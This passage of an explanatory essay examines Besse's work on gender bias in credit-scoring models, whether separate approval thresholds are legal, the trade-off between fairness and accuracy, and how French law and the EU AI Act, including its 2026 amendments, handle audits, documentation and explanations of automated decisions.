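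Besse and his co-authors give a similar warning in their 2020 survey. When they lowered the women's threshold until the disparate impact was close to 0.8, false positives among women rose sharply. They write that more than half of the women who should have been refused were approved. That is hardly possible with a disparate impact of 0.8, so they probably mean that more than half of the approved women should have been refused. The problem hardly showed in overall accuracy, because women are a minority in the data. They call false positives the most important type of error and say the procedure may be legally unfair.

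European consumer law also reflects Goglin's worry. Chhun and colleagues explain that it requires lenders to assess creditworthiness mainly for the borrower's sake, so the greater danger is a loan that the customer can't repay. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, puts more weight on the danger that a good borrower is refused.

The statistician Gilbert Saporta raises a more general objection in *Équité en apprentissage automatique*, a 2022 issue of Statistique et Société that carried Besse's article. He writes that "we cannot expect algorithms to correct inequalities". The issue's editor, the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid, replies that leading researchers on fairness see AI as an opportunity to deal with discrimination better. Someone who agrees with Saporta can still object to the logistic regression, because it made the existing inequality worse.

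### Are separate thresholds legal?

If a man and a woman each have an estimated 40% chance of repaying, she gets the loan under Besse's corrected forest and he doesn't. The correction therefore creates the kind of case that a paired test detects, and by the standard of the 2018 article, the man has suffered discrimination.

The closest European ruling, the Test-Achats case of 2011, concerns insurance. The EU's Court of Justice held that insurers may not set premiums or benefits by sex, even when statistics support the difference. The ban took effect in December 2012. European Commission guidelines still allow insurers to charge more for cars with powerful engines, which men drive more often, because engine size is directly related to risk. They don't allow insurers to set prices by a driver's height, which is related to sex but not to risk.

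Test-Achats didn't concern credit, and EU law lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, but it is far from clear that a private bank could rely on this exception for thresholds it chose itself. There is also little relevant case law. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, note that the Court's decisions on indirect discrimination focus on equal pay. Chhun and colleagues say only that group thresholds "may raise legal or ethical questions". Until a court or legislature settles the matter, a European bank that used Besse's thresholds would be taking a serious legal risk.

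### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

According to the 2018 article, avoiding discrimination means accepting a less predictive model. Chhun and colleagues largely agree, and illustrate the point with two groups of 100 loan applicants. In the first group 80 would repay, and in the second 50 would. A perfect model approves only those 130 people. If the bank must approve 60 people from each group, it has to refuse 20 people in the first who would repay and accept 10 in the second who would not. Any other common approval rate between 50% and 80% also produces at least 30 mistakes.

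Requiring equal approval rates lowers accuracy whenever the groups actually repay at different rates. Error rates can be equal without any loss of accuracy, since a perfect model makes no errors in either group. But real models do make errors, and the quickest way to equalise their error rates is often to make more errors in one group, which lowers accuracy.

A better model can sometimes improve both accuracy and fairness. Chhun and colleagues cite 2026 research by Bachoc, Bolte, Boustany and Loubes, which suggests that models learn the patterns of majority groups before those of minorities. Stopping training early, or using a model that is too simple, can therefore amplify bias. Besse's random forest was both more accurate and fairer than his regression, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

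Kirat and colleagues give an artificial example where the choice is harder. A model trained to minimise its average error is correct for 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. One trained to minimise the error of the worst-off group is correct for 83% and 82%. The second model is less accurate overall unless the minority makes up more than about 37% of the population, but many people would still prefer it.

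Besse's experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose today. The census data are from 1994, when $50,000 was worth more than $100,000 is now, and they record income instead of loan repayment. Plenty of people with modest incomes repay their loans, so the mistakes in the table are not defaults. A bank would need to repeat the experiment on its own borrowers and estimate whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

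## Who should run the audit, and what the law lets them see

A bank that sets a lower threshold for women knows what it did and why, but its customers usually don't, so someone outside the bank has to check. In 2018 Besse and his co-authors hoped for a mix of regulators, journalists, professional codes and private labels. By 2022 he relied instead on a file that the law requires the supplier to write.

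### The French debate of 2016 to 2018

The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 applied the idea of loyalty (loyauté), or fair dealing, to online platforms. Besse and colleagues read the Act as mainly obliging platforms to tell users how their algorithms rank what they show. Under their own, more demanding definition, a decision is loyal if it does not rest on a person's membership of a protected minority or on explicit or implicit knowledge of a sensitive characteristic.

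A job site that openly ranks candidates by uninterrupted years of work could satisfy the Act and still be disloyal in the second sense, because career breaks are a proxy for sex. But if "implicit" knowledge is taken literally, almost every model would be disloyal, since most use some proxy for sex. The 2008 law on indirect discrimination is more lenient because it allows such criteria if they are justified.

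In 2017 the CNIL held a national debate on the ethics of algorithms. Besse, Castets-Renard and Garivier submitted a paper, and the 2018 article grew out of one section of it. Meanwhile Inria, the national computer science institute, proposed TransAlgo, a shared platform for tools produced by five working groups. One group was to cover bias, reproducibility and explanation in learning algorithms, and Besse and colleagues offered their article as a contribution to its work. In their conclusion they list TransAlgo among private initiatives, although Inria is a national institute, and say these initiatives had barely started and would be hard to fund.

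In 2018 a government commission led by the mathematician Cédric Villani called for a "discrimination impact assessment". The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already provided for impact assessments, but these cover the protection of individuals' personal data, not effects on groups. The new assessment would make indirect discrimination easier to prove and punish. Besse and colleagues point out that the Villani report does not mention disparate impact, the existing American measure. In 2021 Besse presented his credit-score example as a set of tools for the missing assessment.

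### Who has to explain a decision

French law has restricted decisions based solely on an automated profile since 1978. Besse and colleagues say that few organisations obeyed the rule and that, by 2018, nobody had been punished for breaking it. The GDPR has a similar rule but allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Loans, leases and most online services involve a contract, so the exceptions cover much of everyday life.

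Public bodies have stricter duties. If an administration uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone, it must tell them. On request it must also disclose:

- how far the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it used and where they came from
- the parameters, and any weights, applied to that person's case
- the operations it carried out

A law of June 2018 made a decision void if the administration leaves out the notice. For fully automated decisions, it also requires the administration to understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person.

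An administration may withhold secrets protected by law, but the Constitutional Council limited this exception in 2018. If an administration can't explain how an algorithm works without revealing a secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the administration's control and approval. Both limits apply only to fully automated decisions, so an official who reviews the result can still use a partly secret algorithm.

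Companies that rely on the contract or consent exception must disclose the rules and main characteristics of the processing on request, again except for protected secrets. Besse and colleagues complain that the exemption for secrets substantially weakens this duty, even though companies could easily describe their rules without giving secrets away.

The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed that loophole. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's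 interest in access. But even a good explanation of one refusal does not give the approval rates for women and men.

Parcoursup, the state platform for admission to higher education, is an example of partial transparency. The government published its code, but universities could keep their local rules for assessing applicants confidential, and indirect discrimination is most likely at that stage. In 2022 Besse gave the example of institutions that weight applications by the applicant's school, which can favour pupils from city-centre schools over those from the suburbs.

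### Regulators, charters and labels

Besse and colleagues concluded in 2018 that no single organisation could check whether algorithms were loyal. They wanted several counter-powers and discussed three kinds of control.

The first candidates to run the audit were public institutions: the CNIL, the consumer-protection and anti-fraud office (DGCCRF), the competition authority and the courts. Besse and colleagues doubted that these bodies had the means. They hoped that journalists and non-profit groups would help, but thought such efforts were at an early stage and short of money.

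Ethical charters could guide developers where the law was vague. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had suggested a Hippocratic oath for data scientists, and statisticians already had professional codes. But Besse and colleagues warned against simply copying those codes, because informed consent, for example, is different when a website collects it.

Their last option was an external audit leading to an independent label for fair use of data. O'Neil's company ORCAA and the start-up Maathics already proposed this. The argument was that the public could hardly trust companies selling AI without some check on them.

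A label has its own problems, which the article does not discuss. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, or submit only its least controversial model. A label also doesn't show which measure the auditor used. It would be more useful if it came with the disparate impact, the confidence interval, the population tested and the date.

The only French scheme that Besse describes in 2022 came from LNE, the national metrology laboratory, which had begun certifying how companies develop AI. Besse notes that this does not certify the finished product, which would require standards that did not yet exist. A company could therefore follow a certified process and still sell a model with a disparate impact of 0.4.

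In 2018 Besse and colleagues thought it was too early for more legislation, except perhaps a law requiring companies to publish an algorithm's error rate, much as pollsters must publish margins of error.

### From charters to legal conformity

By January 2020, Besse was advising people to trust the law rather than ethics, in his slides for a public talk, *IA, Lois & Éthique* (Besse, 2020). A year later he argued that the public would trust legal protection more than good intentions, because commercial companies exist to make profits. In December 2022 he went further, writing that the repeated convictions of large digital companies, especially for abusing a dominant market position, proved that charters were useless.

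This evidence is weaker than he suggests. Those companies had broken competition law, which is binding, so their convictions also cast doubt on how well the law deters them. His argument from profit is better, since a company loses almost nothing by signing a charter that nobody enforces.

### The audit file

The law Besse had in mind was the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. It imposes duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. Besse built his proposal on the technical documentation that the draft required. An adequate file would cover:

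- **Data:** their source, how well they represent the people concerned, missing or unusual values, under-represented groups and any societal bias
- **Performance:** error rates on independent test data, overall and by group, with reasons for the choice of measure
- **Design:** the algorithm and its settings, the compromises between privacy, accuracy, explanation and fairness, and any correction for bias
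- **Use:** logs of the system's operation, so that someone can notice if it deteriorates or starts to treat a group worse

Besse adds the three levels of bias, with confidence intervals. The draft did not explicitly mention differences between groups in false positives and false negatives, but he considers them part of any competent evaluation.

He also warns developers to test on data like those the system will process in use, including all their defects. A random subset of the training database is not enough, although academics often use one. His own census experiment used one too, which is acceptable in a teaching example, but a bank that did the same would not meet his standard.

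Besse says the file reverses the burden of proof, because the provider must be able to show that the designer did what was technically possible. This is a duty of effort, so a provider could document every reasonable step and still have a very unequal model, unless some other rule limited the result.

The reversal also matters less in court than it might seem. In French civil cases, under the law of 2008, a person who alleges discrimination must present facts that suggest it, and the defendant must then justify its conduct. Besse recognises that claimants have difficulty getting these facts, and he criticises the draft for giving the information to the deployer, such as a bank, rather than to the person it turned down.

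### Can outsiders test a system without the file?

Besse's credit model passed a paired test despite a large gap between women and men. He concludes that only a rigorous analysis of "loyal" documentation can show convincingly that an algorithm does not discriminate. He once asked for loyalty from the algorithm, but now he also needs it from the people who write its documentation, who work for the provider and have an interest in leaving out a bad result. Besse accepts that an outside assessor would need advanced skills to spot omissions, deliberate or not.

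His claim that it is "mission impossible" for an affected person to prove algorithmic discrimination is too pessimistic, like his 2021 conclusion about audits after the fact. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminated indirectly by sex. The campaign group Global Witness had bought advertisements without targeting either sex, then used the figures that Facebook gives advertisers to see how many men and women had been shown each one, so it didn't need a design file. However, the decision is only a recommendation, and Facebook's owner, Meta, disagreed with it.

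That method worked because Facebook supplied a breakdown by sex, which banks do not publish for their refusals. A record of decisions by group is therefore most useful to an outside auditor. The design file is more useful afterwards, for finding the cause of a gap and judging the company's justification.

### The draft AI Act and the law as adopted

Besse regretted that the draft AI Act did not say how to measure discrimination. The Commission's preparatory white paper had mentioned non-discrimination sixteen times, but the principle did not appear explicitly in the draft's articles. The Act adopted in 2024 is more explicit. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, but it sets no ratio, threshold or margin of error.

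Providers must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate" (Article 13) and declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it (Article 15). This partly meets the 2018 request for published error rates, but the figures go to deployers in the instructions for use and need not come with a confidence interval.

Technical standards could fill in the missing details. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU publishes in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If a later standard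 specifies a measure of bias, the standards bodies will have made the choice that Besse thought public authorities were unlikely to make.

His second complaint was that the draft required providers to look for bias but not to reduce it. That is no longer true, because Article 10 now requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" biases. How much reduction is appropriate is still unsettled, as is whether separate thresholds for women and men are legal.

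Besse also thought the draft neglected the people affected. Article 86 now entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main reasons for that decision. Some deployers must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before using a system. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, this duty applies to public authorities and those who evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A private employer that buys software to sort CVs generally has no such duty. The assessment resembles the one Villani wanted, but a deployer can complete it without calculating any ratios.

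Besse objected that a lift with rudimentary built-in logic would need certification by an outside body, while suppliers of most systems for credit, employment or justice would declare their own compliance. The adopted Act keeps this arrangement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies. It also notes that makers of some regulated products can rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment, which slightly weakens Besse's contrast.

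### The duties now start in December 2027

The same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in credit, hiring and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement does not explicitly cover the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those delayed, so people may be unable to use the right before December 2027.

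A supplier that lawfully puts a hiring system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Many suppliers retrain their models regularly, so how long they stay exempt will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for the opposite reason to Besse. She thinks its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", a way for the EU to gain time. But going sixteen months without these protections is a real change for someone refused a loan in 2026.

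### Who may see the file, and who may see ethnic data

In 2022 Besse asked who besides the deployer would be able to read the documentation, and expected each country to decide. The Act gives access to the national authorities that supervise the market. For banks, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, which in France is the ACPR. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, recommended in 2022 that the CNIL become the national authority for AI, especially for public systems.

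Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Under the 2026 amendments, they request them from the market authority, which must respond without undue delay. They also keep any existing power to question companies directly. Journalists, campaign groups and rejected applicants have no equivalent right to these documents.

Even with the file, an auditor can't measure ethnic bias without knowing people's ethnic origin. Besse therefore welcomed Article 10(5) of the draft, which allowed providers to process sensitive data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. He said it avoided "a form of hypocrisy", since a ban on collecting ethnic data makes ethnic discrimination harder to see. He supports the point with his experiment on gender, but that experiment did not need the exception. The definition of sensitive data in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*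 covers ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among others, but not sex or age.

The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The article allows these additional organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Anyone using the permission must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

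These safeguards protect people's privacy but make an independent audit harder. An auditor who arrives after the deletion can't repeat the calculation, and the ban on access may keep outsiders from seeing the individual records at all. Besse's method partly solves this, because his confidence interval needs only the four counts in the table of decisions. A company could share these without revealing anyone's origin, provided none of the counts is very small. The auditor could then check the arithmetic but would have to trust the company's counts.

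Besse also wonders whether deployers should ask for free and informed consent before they collect such data. Consent would give people more control, but those who agree to state their origin may not represent all applicants.
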